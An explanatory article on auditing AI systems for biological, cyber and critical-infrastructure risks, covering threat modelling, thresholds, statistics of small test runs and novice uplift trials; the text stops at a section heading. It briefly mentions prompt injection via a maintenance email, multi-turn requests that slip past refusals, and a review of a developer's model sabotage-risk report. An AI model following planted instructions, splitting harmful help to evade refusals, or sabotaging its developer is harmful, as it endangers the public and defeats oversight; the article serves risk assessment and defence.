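# Safety and security audits of AI systems for biological, cyber and critical infrastructure risks

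## What is a safety and security audit of an AI system?

An audit of an AI system is a structured check of the system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated claims or standards, ending in a reported conclusion. The word is most familiar from accounting, where an outside firm examines a company's books and tells investors whether the figures are accurate. An AI developer may similarly claim that its chatbot gives a novice no real help towards a biological weapon, or that its filters stop nearly all attempts at misuse, and outsiders have few ways to check.

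Safety and security audits examine claims of this kind. The US government has singled out three areas where such claims matter most: biology, computer security, and critical infrastructure such as power and water supplies.

### Models, systems and agents

A model is the trained core of an AI product. It is a file of numbers called weights, often billions of them, which a computer uses to turn an input such as a typed question into an output such as an answer. A system is the model plus everything around it, including the developer's standing instructions, the filters on inputs and outputs, the tools the model can use and the accounts through which people reach it. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, makes a similar distinction. Its official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023),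 defines a model as "a component of an information system" and a system as any software, hardware or tool that runs wholly or partly on AI.

An agent is a system that works towards a goal over many steps. It issues a command, receives the result and issues the next command, with little or no human help. An agent with access to a computer can scan a network for weak points itself, rather than just explain how to do it, as a chat assistant would.

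The same model is usually used in several systems, and a test of one may reveal little about the others. The proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists what a developer can change without changing the model: standing instructions, filters, tools, memory and limits on how often a customer can send requests. A modest change to any of these can make misuse easier or a harmful failure more likely.

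### Safety, security and the words for danger

Safety concerns harm that the system causes, such as when an agent in charge of a pumping station misreads a sensor and floods the building. Security concerns harm that an adversary does to the system, such as copying the model's weights, or through it, such as using the model to write attack code.

Brundage and colleagues draw the line between safety and security differently. They class deliberate misuse, such as asking a chatbot for advice on poisoning someone, as a safety problem, and use "security" for protecting the AI system itself, along with its surrounding infrastructure, intellectual property and user data. Anyone comparing two audits needs to check which usage each one follows, because a finding of "no security failures" may or may not cover misuse.

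Engineers and computer security specialists have also long distinguished between the hazards, threats and vulnerabilities that can lead to an accident or attack. A hazard is anything that could do harm. A threat is a person, group or event that could bring the harm about, and a vulnerability is a weakness that would let it happen. At a waterworks, the pump that doses chlorine is a hazard because too much chlorine poisons the supply. An angry former contractor is a threat, and his still-active login is a vulnerability.

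AI can create or worsen hazards, threats and vulnerabilities. The waterworks may let an AI agent set the chlorine dose, which creates a new hazard. The contractor may have an AI assistant that writes better attack code than he could, which makes him a more capable threat. Or the agent may follow instructions that somebody has hidden in a maintenance email, a new vulnerability that an auditor who looked only for the contractor would miss.

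### Evaluations, red teaming and audits

An evaluation is a test, or set of tests, of what a system can do or how it behaves, such as a hundred scored exam questions on virology. Red teaming is testing in which people or programs play the attacker. Executive Order 14110 defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often conducted under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation.

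An evaluation usually produces a number that testers can compare across models, while a red team produces a list of vulnerabilities. If a red team finds none, the system may be robust, or the team may have lacked skill or time. Brundage and colleagues point out that the results depend on how good the testers are.

An audit draws on both and adds other evidence, such as internal documents, computer logs and interviews with staff. It also has to reach a judgement. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as work in which a third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, with "deep, secure access to non-public information". By "frontier" they mean general-purpose AI whose performance is no more than a year behind the best available, and they focus mainly on models whose weights the developer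 keeps private.

The tasks can give opposite answers. Suppose a company states that it tested its model for biological risks before release. To verify the claim, the auditor checks the logs: did the test take place, on the version that customers received, with the result the company published? To evaluate the practice, the auditor asks whether the test was good enough, measured against the company's own policy, the applicable rules and what careful competitors do. A company that ran a feeble test and described it honestly passes the verification and fails the evaluation. (Evaluation in this definition is a wider activity than a single test, since it also takes in how an organisation behaves.)

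Very few current assessments meet the definition. Brundage and colleagues concluded that, as of December 2025, frontier AI auditing in their sense did not yet exist. Most outside testers had the same access as ordinary customers, and most of their work examined the technical systems, often only the models, with little attention to the companies. The closest to an exception was a review by METR, a non-profit testing organisation, of a report in which the developer Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own model. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest of four proposed AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit gives.

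### Who does the checking

Internal assessors work for the developer. They have the best access and know the product, but their colleagues are waiting to launch it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their assessments or sign off early so that a release stays on schedule. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as an example of the harm this conflict can do when a manufacturer certifies too much of its own work.

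Government assessors include Britain's AI Security Institute and an American body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its current name. The latest change followed a September 2026 order in which President Donald Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* explains that the new term for now covers exactly the same technologies as the old one, so CAISSI tests ordinary present-day AI.

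According to Brundage and colleagues, the British and American government institutes found safety problems in AI systems before release, and developers then fixed them. But government assessors answer to politicians. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials into the White House, closer to its decisions on AI.

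Third-party assessors are independent of both the developer and the state. Brundage and colleagues want them to do most of the auditing, with governments setting the rules and supervising the auditors, because public agencies struggle to hire enough specialists and keep pace with the technology. Their case is reasonable, though some of these researchers work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would gain from the arrangement.

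American officials and companies have recently discussed using all of these assessors together. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the federal task force on AI that Trump announced in October 2026, told an interviewer that developers must test before release. He also suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. A few weeks earlier, the heads of several large AI companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It provides for internal monitoring teams, outside assessments and board committees to receive the audit reports, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026).

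It is less clear what the accord's auditors would examine. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, which draws on Reuters, describes their job as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended. That is a reasonable test of reliability, but it could miss misuse entirely. A coding assistant that helps a criminal break into a bank's network may be working as designed, even though its designers did not want criminals to use it.

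### Why biology, cyber and infrastructure go together

The grouping of biological, cyber and critical infrastructure risks comes from section 2(a) of Executive Order 14110. Under the principle that AI "must be safe and secure", Biden called for action on AI systems' "most pressing security risks", including those that concern "biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, and other national security dangers". According to the same paragraph, tests help to ensure that AI systems work as intended and withstand misuse or dangerous modification. These tests include "post-deployment performance monitoring", which means watching a system after its release, when its users and software continue to change.

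The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" suggests why these dangers belong together, though the order doesn't explain this directly. The term covers large general-purpose models that do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Examples in the order include a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and one that automatically finds and exploits software flaws across a wide range of targets. In both cases, the worry is that a person with modest skills could do what once took a team of specialists, and harm people who had never used the AI system. An attack on a power grid or a water supply would also harm such people.

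The three risks are also linked in practice. An attacker can reach a pumping station through its computers, so tests of an AI system's hacking ability are directly relevant to the safety of infrastructure. Biological risk is less closely connected, because someone still has to do physical work in a laboratory. For all three, much of the expertise needed to design a realistic test is in government. In November 2024, the US AI Safety Institute set up a joint testing group, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which included the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. MeriTalk's *NIST AISI Establishes New Taskforce* lists chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among the subjects the group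 would test, along with nuclear security and conventional military capabilities.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025), but the government continued to group these risks together. TRAINS kept growing and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. Trump's own task force will look at biosecurity, energy, transport and the water supply together with cybersecurity, according to press accounts such as Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, though the White House had published few details.

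Government policy does not always group these three risks together, though. When the Commerce Department set up CAISI in 2025, it told the centre to concentrate on "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a list that omits critical infrastructure. CAISI's page uses the same wording. A further executive order, issued in June 2026, lets companies submit their most advanced models for government review before release. THE Journal's *White House Issues New AI Security Framework* (2026) describes the order's focus as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Researchers at IAPS, a policy institute, objected that officials deciding which models to cover should also consider chemical and biological capabilities, or the government might not anticipate those dangers.

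### What an audit can examine

An auditor can study what a model can do without safeguards, what a user can get out of the finished product, or how the organisation behind it behaves. These approaches can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose a company called Larch sells a coding assistant and claims that it poses little risk to the controllers that run water pumps.

The auditors first test the model's raw capability. Larch gives them a version without safeguards, and they set it fifty break-in tasks on a simulated waterworks. It completes thirty, so they conclude that the model has a dangerous ability.

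Next they test the system with its safeguards, opening ordinary customer accounts and attempting the same fifty tasks through the product on sale. The safeguards are training to refuse such requests, a filter on the system's answers and checks on new users. They complete only one task, and this time they conclude that a customer who makes this much effort will get very little help.

The auditors then examine the organisation by reading its records and interviewing its staff. They learn that a partner firm has been using the model without the filter, and that former employees can still log in to a server that holds a copy of the weights. An engineer also loosened the filter a month after the product tests because customers had complained about refusals, and nobody at Larch was responsible for retesting it. The auditors conclude that Larch cannot support its claim.

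Each of these findings is correct, but reading any one of them as a verdict on the whole is what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. Larch's case includes several of the kinds they describe. A test of the public product misses the partner's riskier version. The loosened filter makes an accurate result out of date, which is one reason for continuous monitoring. The exposed server undermines the safeguards on the public product, because a thief with the weights can run the model without any of Larch's filters. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen. They also describe an error that Larch's auditors might have made themselves. A model may refuse a harmful request in one conversation but still answer it across several, in parts that each look safe but are harmful when combined.

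For these reasons Brundage and colleagues treat the company as the most important thing to audit, but it is also the hardest to see from outside. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on their published safety policies, and gives one of them 25% for having outsiders repeat its tests. The company had promised external red teaming, but had not committed to letting third parties run or check its benchmarks or its studies of how much the model helps people. Such a grade measures what a company has promised in writing, and checking whether its staff keep the promise requires access to the company's records.

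Tests of raw capability are still necessary. Safeguards can fail, and anyone who steals the model can remove them, which may be why Executive Order 14110 counted a model as dual-use even when its developer had added safeguards. These tests can also save a lot of work. If Larch's bare model had failed all fifty tasks, even after skilled testers had done their best to help it succeed, the loosened filter would have mattered far less for the waterworks. How far that inference can be trusted depends on how closely the fifty tasks resemble what a real attacker would have to do.

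## How is a hazard turned into something that can be tested?

Larch's auditors needed a reason to choose those fifty tasks over others. Auditors can't test a hazard such as "an attack on a waterworks" directly, because a complete test would mean giving people the AI system and letting them attack one. Instead, they work out the steps an attacker would have to take, identify the one where an AI system's help would matter most, and build a safe test that resembles it.

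Older industries call this work risk modelling. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines it as laying out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, then estimating the likelihood and severity of each path. When the path includes an adversary who intends harm, the exercise is usually called threat modelling.

### Choosing the outcome and the attacker

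*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the two classic techniques for assessing risk. A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An event tree starts from one event, such as a failed part, and traces its possible consequences.

For biology, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommends working back from the worst outcomes. In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the centre's commentary on a 2025 US government plan, Melissa Hopkins advises CAISI to rank biological risks by outcome, with pandemics at the top. CAISI should then identify the capabilities that could lead to those outcomes, and only after that build evaluations. She argues that dozens of tests for every sort of biological harm would be hard to maintain and could draw attention towards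 lesser dangers.

Testers who start from a short list of outcomes may miss a route to harm that isn't on the list. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that traces paths forward from what the AI system can do and back from the areas of life it could damage. This method is more thorough, but Murray and Barrett's team warn that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

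The threat model then specifies who could cause the harm, by what route and with what resources. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) sorts cyberattacks by attacker, target and method. It drops combinations that seemed unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and those where AI seemed likely to add little, which leaves nine scenarios. This made the work manageable, but attacks by hobbyists on critical infrastructure are worth keeping if AI can raise a hobbyist's skill to a professional's level.

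A threat model also needs a baseline, which is what the attacker could do without AI. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a ladder on which every attacker starts with some rungs in place, AI adds a few more, and others are still missing. The test should measure the rungs that AI adds.

### Finding the stage that stops most attackers

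Testers next break the route into stages and estimate the chance of getting through each one. Suppose a route to some harm has five stages. Four are fairly easy, and an attacker passes each with probability 0.8. The fifth is hard, with a probability of only 0.05. (All these numbers are invented.) The attacker has to pass all five, so the probabilities multiply:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05 ≈ 0.02

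The whole attempt succeeds about 2% of the time. How much an AI system changes that depends on where it helps.

| What the AI system changes | Chance that the whole attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% |
| One easy stage rises from 0.8 to 1 | 2.6% |
| All four easy stages rise from 0.8 to 1 | 5% |
| The hard stage rises from 0.05 to 0.25 | 10% |

The hard stage of an attack is the best one to test because it is the bottleneck. An AI system that helps with the hard stage, but still leaves the attacker failing three times in four, adds more danger than one that guarantees success at every easy stage.

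Finding the bottleneck in a real case takes judgement. Murray and Barrett's team report a study by Rodriguez and colleagues that drew on more than 12,000 incidents in which attackers used AI. Experts counted a step as a bottleneck if it took at least a tenth of the attack's total resources, and the researchers then measured how much AI reduced the resources that step needed. Murray and Barrett's team prefer to treat the step least likely to succeed as the bottleneck. The two rules can lead to different choices, since an expensive step may be reliable for anyone with the money, while a cheap one may nearly always fail.

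The measured increase in risk also depends on the baseline. Suppose each new AI model raises the chance of success at the hard stage by 0.02 over the model before it. Compared with the previous model, each release adds less than one percentage point to the overall chance of success and looks harmless, yet after ten releases that chance has risen from 2% to 10%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers measure added risk against different baselines, which makes their conclusions hard to compare.

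### Where multiplying the stages misleads

Multiplying the stage probabilities is exact only if each one applies to attackers who have already passed the earlier stages. Testers seldom have such figures and tend to measure each stage separately, which makes the result too low when the same skill helps at several stages. If the one attacker in twenty who can pass the hard stage is an expert who would also pass the other four, 5% of attackers succeed, rather than the 2% that multiplication gives.

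Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a product of this kind for cyberattacks and acknowledge that they neglect correlation between stages. A Bayesian network, a diagram of events and the probabilities that link them, can represent such dependence. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using one to set limits on cyber risk. The drawback, as Jackson and colleagues note, is that experts must supply well-calibrated estimates for all the links.

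Attackers may also have more than one way past a stage. Two independent methods that each work 5% of the time together give almost a 10% chance of getting through. Murray and Quarks's team assumes that every step is required and either succeeds or fails, and calls this a first-order approximation.

If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, fifty attempts would give about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. But if most people fail because they lack the skill, trying again helps them little. Real attackers fall somewhere between these cases, and how much repetition helps them depends on the hazard. A failed break-in may take a hacker a few minutes, while a failed laboratory procedure can take weeks and use up materials.

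Nobody knows how many attackers there are, either. At a 2% success rate, a thousand attackers who each try once a year cause twenty successful attacks a year, while ten attackers cause one every five years. An AI system may also lead more people to try. Murray and Quarks's team asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate AI's effect on one ransomware scenario. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage done, than about the probability that an attacker would succeed at each step.

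### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

Testers can rarely let an AI system carry out the dangerous stage itself, so they design a proxy task, a safe exercise that requires similar abilities. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes how such tasks can rule out a danger. A red team lists the ways someone could cause the harm with an unrestricted system. It then designs tasks that any system capable of those attacks should be able to do, and shows that the system being tested fails them even after extra training on them.

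The argument assumes that the extra training brings out whatever ability the system has, that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers, and that the system does not gain the ability later. If these assumptions hold, a fairly easy task makes a good test, because a system that cannot answer written questions about a procedure is unlikely to coach somebody through it.

Passing the same task proves much less. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports this point from Luca Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), with the example of a model that can answer biology questions but may not be able to help a non-expert make a weapon. To show that a danger exists, testers need a test closer to the real stage, such as a trial in which some people attempt a harmless version of the laboratory work with the AI system and others attempt it without. A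 failure in a realistic trial is harder to interpret, because the participants may have used the system badly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats demonstrated ability as a lower bound on what the system can do.

As AI systems improve, easy tests stop being useful. Anterola and colleagues excluded Cybench, a widely used set of hacking exercises, because the best models already solve about 93% of it. A score that high can no longer rule out the danger, but it cannot confirm it either, because the exercises are too unlike a full attack. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has called for harder evaluations that can both rule out danger and confirm it.

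### What a handful of runs can show

The same AI system may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so testers repeat the task and count the successes. Realistic tests are expensive, so the number of runs is often small, which leaves the true success rate uncertain. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. A 95% interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

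If a system's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − p)^10. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.26, so ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

| Result | Compatible true success rate | Type of 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 successes in 10 runs | up to about 26% | one-sided |
| 3 successes in 10 runs | about 7% to 65% | two-sided |
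| 12 successes in 12 runs | at least about 78% | one-sided |

If the ten failures came from testing the hard stage in the five-stage example, they would not exclude a true success rate of 25% for that stage, the rate at which the whole attack succeeds 10% of the time. Testers would need 59 failures in a row to exclude a rate above 5%, and 299 to exclude a rate above 1%.

Published results can also be uncertain because they come from few runs. Anterola and colleagues cite a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten runs. The 95% interval for its success rate is roughly 3% to 56%. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten runs in one report and six of ten in a later one. That difference could reflect a real improvement or luck.

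An interval also accounts only for random variation, not for a task that poorly resembles the real stage or for testers who keep adding runs until they like the result. Anterola and colleagues therefore want the number of runs fixed in advance. They would also fix the computing budget, because success on this test kept rising as the model could process more text, with no sign of levelling off. Ten failures on a small budget are thus weak evidence that an attacker with a large one would fail.

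### Setting the threshold and fixing the response

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator has decided that a model needs stronger protections. Anthropic, for example, has thresholds for help with biological weapons, and OpenAI has levels for cyber ability.

A threshold is only useful to an auditor if it is precise. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests testing limits on risk by whether different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. This is a good test for capability thresholds too. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold of September 2025, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, refers to "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks", and two careful auditors could easily disagree about what is sufficient.

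Anterola and colleagues propose a more precise rule for the 32-step attack, under which a model would need stronger safeguards once the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate rises above zero. They intend this to prevent a single lucky run from triggering the requirement, but with the exact method they use to calculate the interval, even one success puts the lower end above zero. Requiring the lower end to exceed 5% would take three successes in ten runs. Their simpler rule is still defensible as a deliberately cautious one, since one genuine success proves that the model can complete the attack.

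The developer should also decide beforehand how it will respond to each result. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) list possible responses, including adding safeguards, running deeper tests, notifying the board or a regulator, and halting the release. They argue that setting limits in advance makes it harder for a company to persuade itself, after seeing a result, that the risk is acceptable. Inconclusive results need a planned response too, or they will probably be treated as passes. Someone also has to be responsible for acting on the results, as the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, recommends in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025).

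A company that chooses the outcome, the stage, the task and the threshold determines much of the audit's result before anyone runs a test. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria, rather than only confirm that the company met its own.

### Should the limit be on capability or on risk?

A capability threshold does not specify how much harm to expect from a model that crosses it. Other industries often set limits on the risk itself. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies' safety frameworks typically contain no such numbers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

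Murray and Quarks's team think it is a serious gap when a company never estimates a risk, because the company then can't work out how far its safeguards reduce that risk or whether they are enough. Koessler and colleagues add that companies can set risk limits for different hazards in the same units, such as expected deaths, so that they don't unknowingly accept far more risk from one than from another.

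The main argument against risk limits is that risk estimates are poor. Koessler and colleagues also warn that companies would have an incentive to produce low estimates, and that someone must make an uncomfortable judgement about how much harm is acceptable in return for the benefits. As a compromise, they propose using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

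Several researchers have since tried to build that connection. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) started from a possible trial result in which AI enables a further 10% of science graduates to make a complex virus, and also helps with planning an attack. He estimated that, without further safeguards, the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That amounts to about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, averaged over many possible years, most of which would have no epidemic.

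The estimate is useful because readers can see which assumptions drive it. For example, the number of people able to make such a virus rises about elevenfold, but the yearly risk rises only about sevenfold because Righetti assumes that the newcomers are less likely to try than trained biologists. His 90% ranges are very wide, however, running from 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and from 0.15% to 13% after it. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their median estimates were 0.1% before the change and 0.6% after it. Their broad agreement is somewhat reassuring, but they were reviewing his model, and such attacks are too rare to check the forecasts against events.

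Cyberattacks are common enough to provide better data, but the estimates are still uncertain. Murray and Quarks's team modelled nine scenarios, and in seven of them the AI systems of the time raised the expected damage. The team advises against using its exact numbers to make decisions.

Anterola and colleagues tried to join the two approaches. For each type of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then compared the total with and without AI. They also adjusted for how widely the developer releases the model. On their central assumptions, to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what an open public service allows. They took the $1 billion figure from a California law, which applies it to a single incident, not a year's total. Many of the other inputs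 are their own illustrative guesses.

Their cyber threshold, which a single success would trigger, doesn't depend on this calculation, and they say it would stand even if the harm figures changed. The risk estimate helps to explain why that threshold matters and how strong the safeguards should be. For biology, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

For now, such estimates are probably best used to show which stage deserves a test and where experts disagree. A measured capability is a firmer basis for deciding what to do next. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the developers that sign it to model serious risks with "state of the art" methods. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues reported in September 2026 that they had found no consensus on what those methods are.

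## How are AI assistants tested for help with biological weapons?

Tests of whether an AI assistant could help with a biological weapon vary in cost and realism. The cheapest is a written exam. In more realistic tests, a model has to explain why an experiment failed, experts pose as people trying to misuse it, or researchers compare people who have AI with people who don't. Comparing those two groups in a working laboratory is the test closest to the real danger, and the rarest.

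These methods suit general-purpose assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT. Biological design tools, which learn from protein or genome data, need other tests.

### Exams and troubleshooting questions

A knowledge test is a list of questions with known answers, which a computer can score in minutes. For some years, these tests helped rule out danger because models scored lower than experts. A researcher at METR (2026) points out that models now beat experts on most of them, so the tests no longer help rule it out.

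The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, uses 322 troubleshooting questions to test knowledge of why experiments with viruses fail, which is different from knowing facts about viruses. According to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, each question comes with four to ten statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind a chatbot, and "in silico" means on a computer.) Someone guessing at random would be right only about once in 16 attempts with four statements, and about once in a thousand with ten.

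Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% when SecureBio gave them portions of the test. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties. By May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Scores from different developers may not be strictly comparable. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 279 questions in total and reports an expert average of 21.1% on a text-only version.

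A score of 60% suggests that a model has practical knowledge that few people have, but not that a novice could use that knowledge. The questions describe each problem in an expert's terms, but a novice in a laboratory may not notice a problem until the experiment has failed.

### Expert red teaming

Developers also hire biosecurity specialists to act as people trying to misuse a model. A specialist can ask follow-up questions when the model's answer is vague, judge whether its advice would work, and notice kinds of help that no exam question covers.

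Some of these specialists described their findings to the New York Times in April 2026. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said a chatbot he tested gave him steps he had not thought to ask for. The developer then added safeguards, but Relman considered them insufficient. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, reported answers that combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026).

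The transcripts alone can't settle this disagreement. A red team usually has no baseline, such as what the same person could have done with a search engine. Experts also get more out of a model than most people would, because they know what to ask and which answers to discard. Outsiders can seldom check the findings either, since transcripts are less suitable for publication the more worrying they are.

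### Novices with and without AI, on paper

Zhang's team, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, ran an uplift trial, which compares how people perform with and without AI. The team gave biology novices hard questions and computer tasks from eight sets of tests. Some novices worked with several leading models from mid-2025, and others with the internet alone.

Novices averaged over 17% accuracy with AI, compared with about 5% without it. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a right answer with AI by the odds without it. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI narrowly beat the experts.

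| Who took the Virology Capabilities Test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% |
| Virology experts, without AI | 22.2% |
| Novices with AI models of mid-2025 | 27.7% |
| Latest AI models alone, May 2026 | 55% to 61% |

The comparison with experts somewhat favors the novices, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The sample was also small. Ten people did all the written tests, switching between working with and without AI, and another 47 did the programming tasks, usually one each.

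AI gave no advantage in one of the eight sets of tests, a long virology exercise. All participants had received the key scientific paper, and the researchers suspect this removed the part of the job where AI would have helped most. If so, the benefit of AI on some tasks may come largely from finding the right source.

The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, while novices who could consult models scored 25%. The novices were evidently ignoring good advice or asking for it badly. The measured uplift could therefore grow as users become more skilled, even if the models stay the same.

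### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest laboratory trial of this question. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges, were off.

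Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a stand-in virus that was not dangerous. Staff gave them safety training, a stocked laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Participants had to work out the method and choose the materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could repeat a task as often as they liked.

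The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was the share of people who completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the stand-in virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. Staff lowered the pass mark for virus production after the study ended, but before they knew who was in which group.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant, although the AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. Growing cells came closest to significance, with success rates of 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference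 on that task was significant (79.7% with AI and 62.5% without). However, that comparison excludes everyone who dropped out, and it is one of many in the study.

The AI group also tended to get further before failing. Hong's team broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

Because so few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a post-hoc statistical model. The model estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62 (more than two and a half times as likely). It gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

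### Why the result leaves the question open

Only nine people in the trial completed the core sequence, so chance could have reversed the result. The AI group would have come out ahead if two more of its members had finished.

The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, far more than did, and they chose the number of participants to detect a gap of that size. At the completion rate they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial was therefore likely to find "no significant difference" even if AI gave moderate help. The pooled estimate doesn't prove that it did, because its interval includes no effect and some reduction in success, and because the researchers turned to it only after the main measure had produced so few successes.

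The trial is still good evidence against a very large effect. A standard calculation from the same counts puts the difference between the groups between about 10 percentage points worse with AI and about 7 points better. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had assumed a gain of 10 percentage points in his estimate of bioterrorism risk. A gain that large looks unlikely for these novices and these models.

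The trial also found less benefit from AI than experts had expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong's team quotes forecasts of 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. Several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after learning the result, according to the METR researcher, who helped run the trial.

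It is harder to judge how well the trial represents a real attacker's situation. The trial was too easy in that participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, and the researchers had simplified the DNA work. But it was also too hard, because participants worked only four hours a day, could not study at home and had only four hours of training in how to use AI. Two-fifths of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, though a photograph might have helped it to diagnose a problem.

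The study's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, which had one seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice

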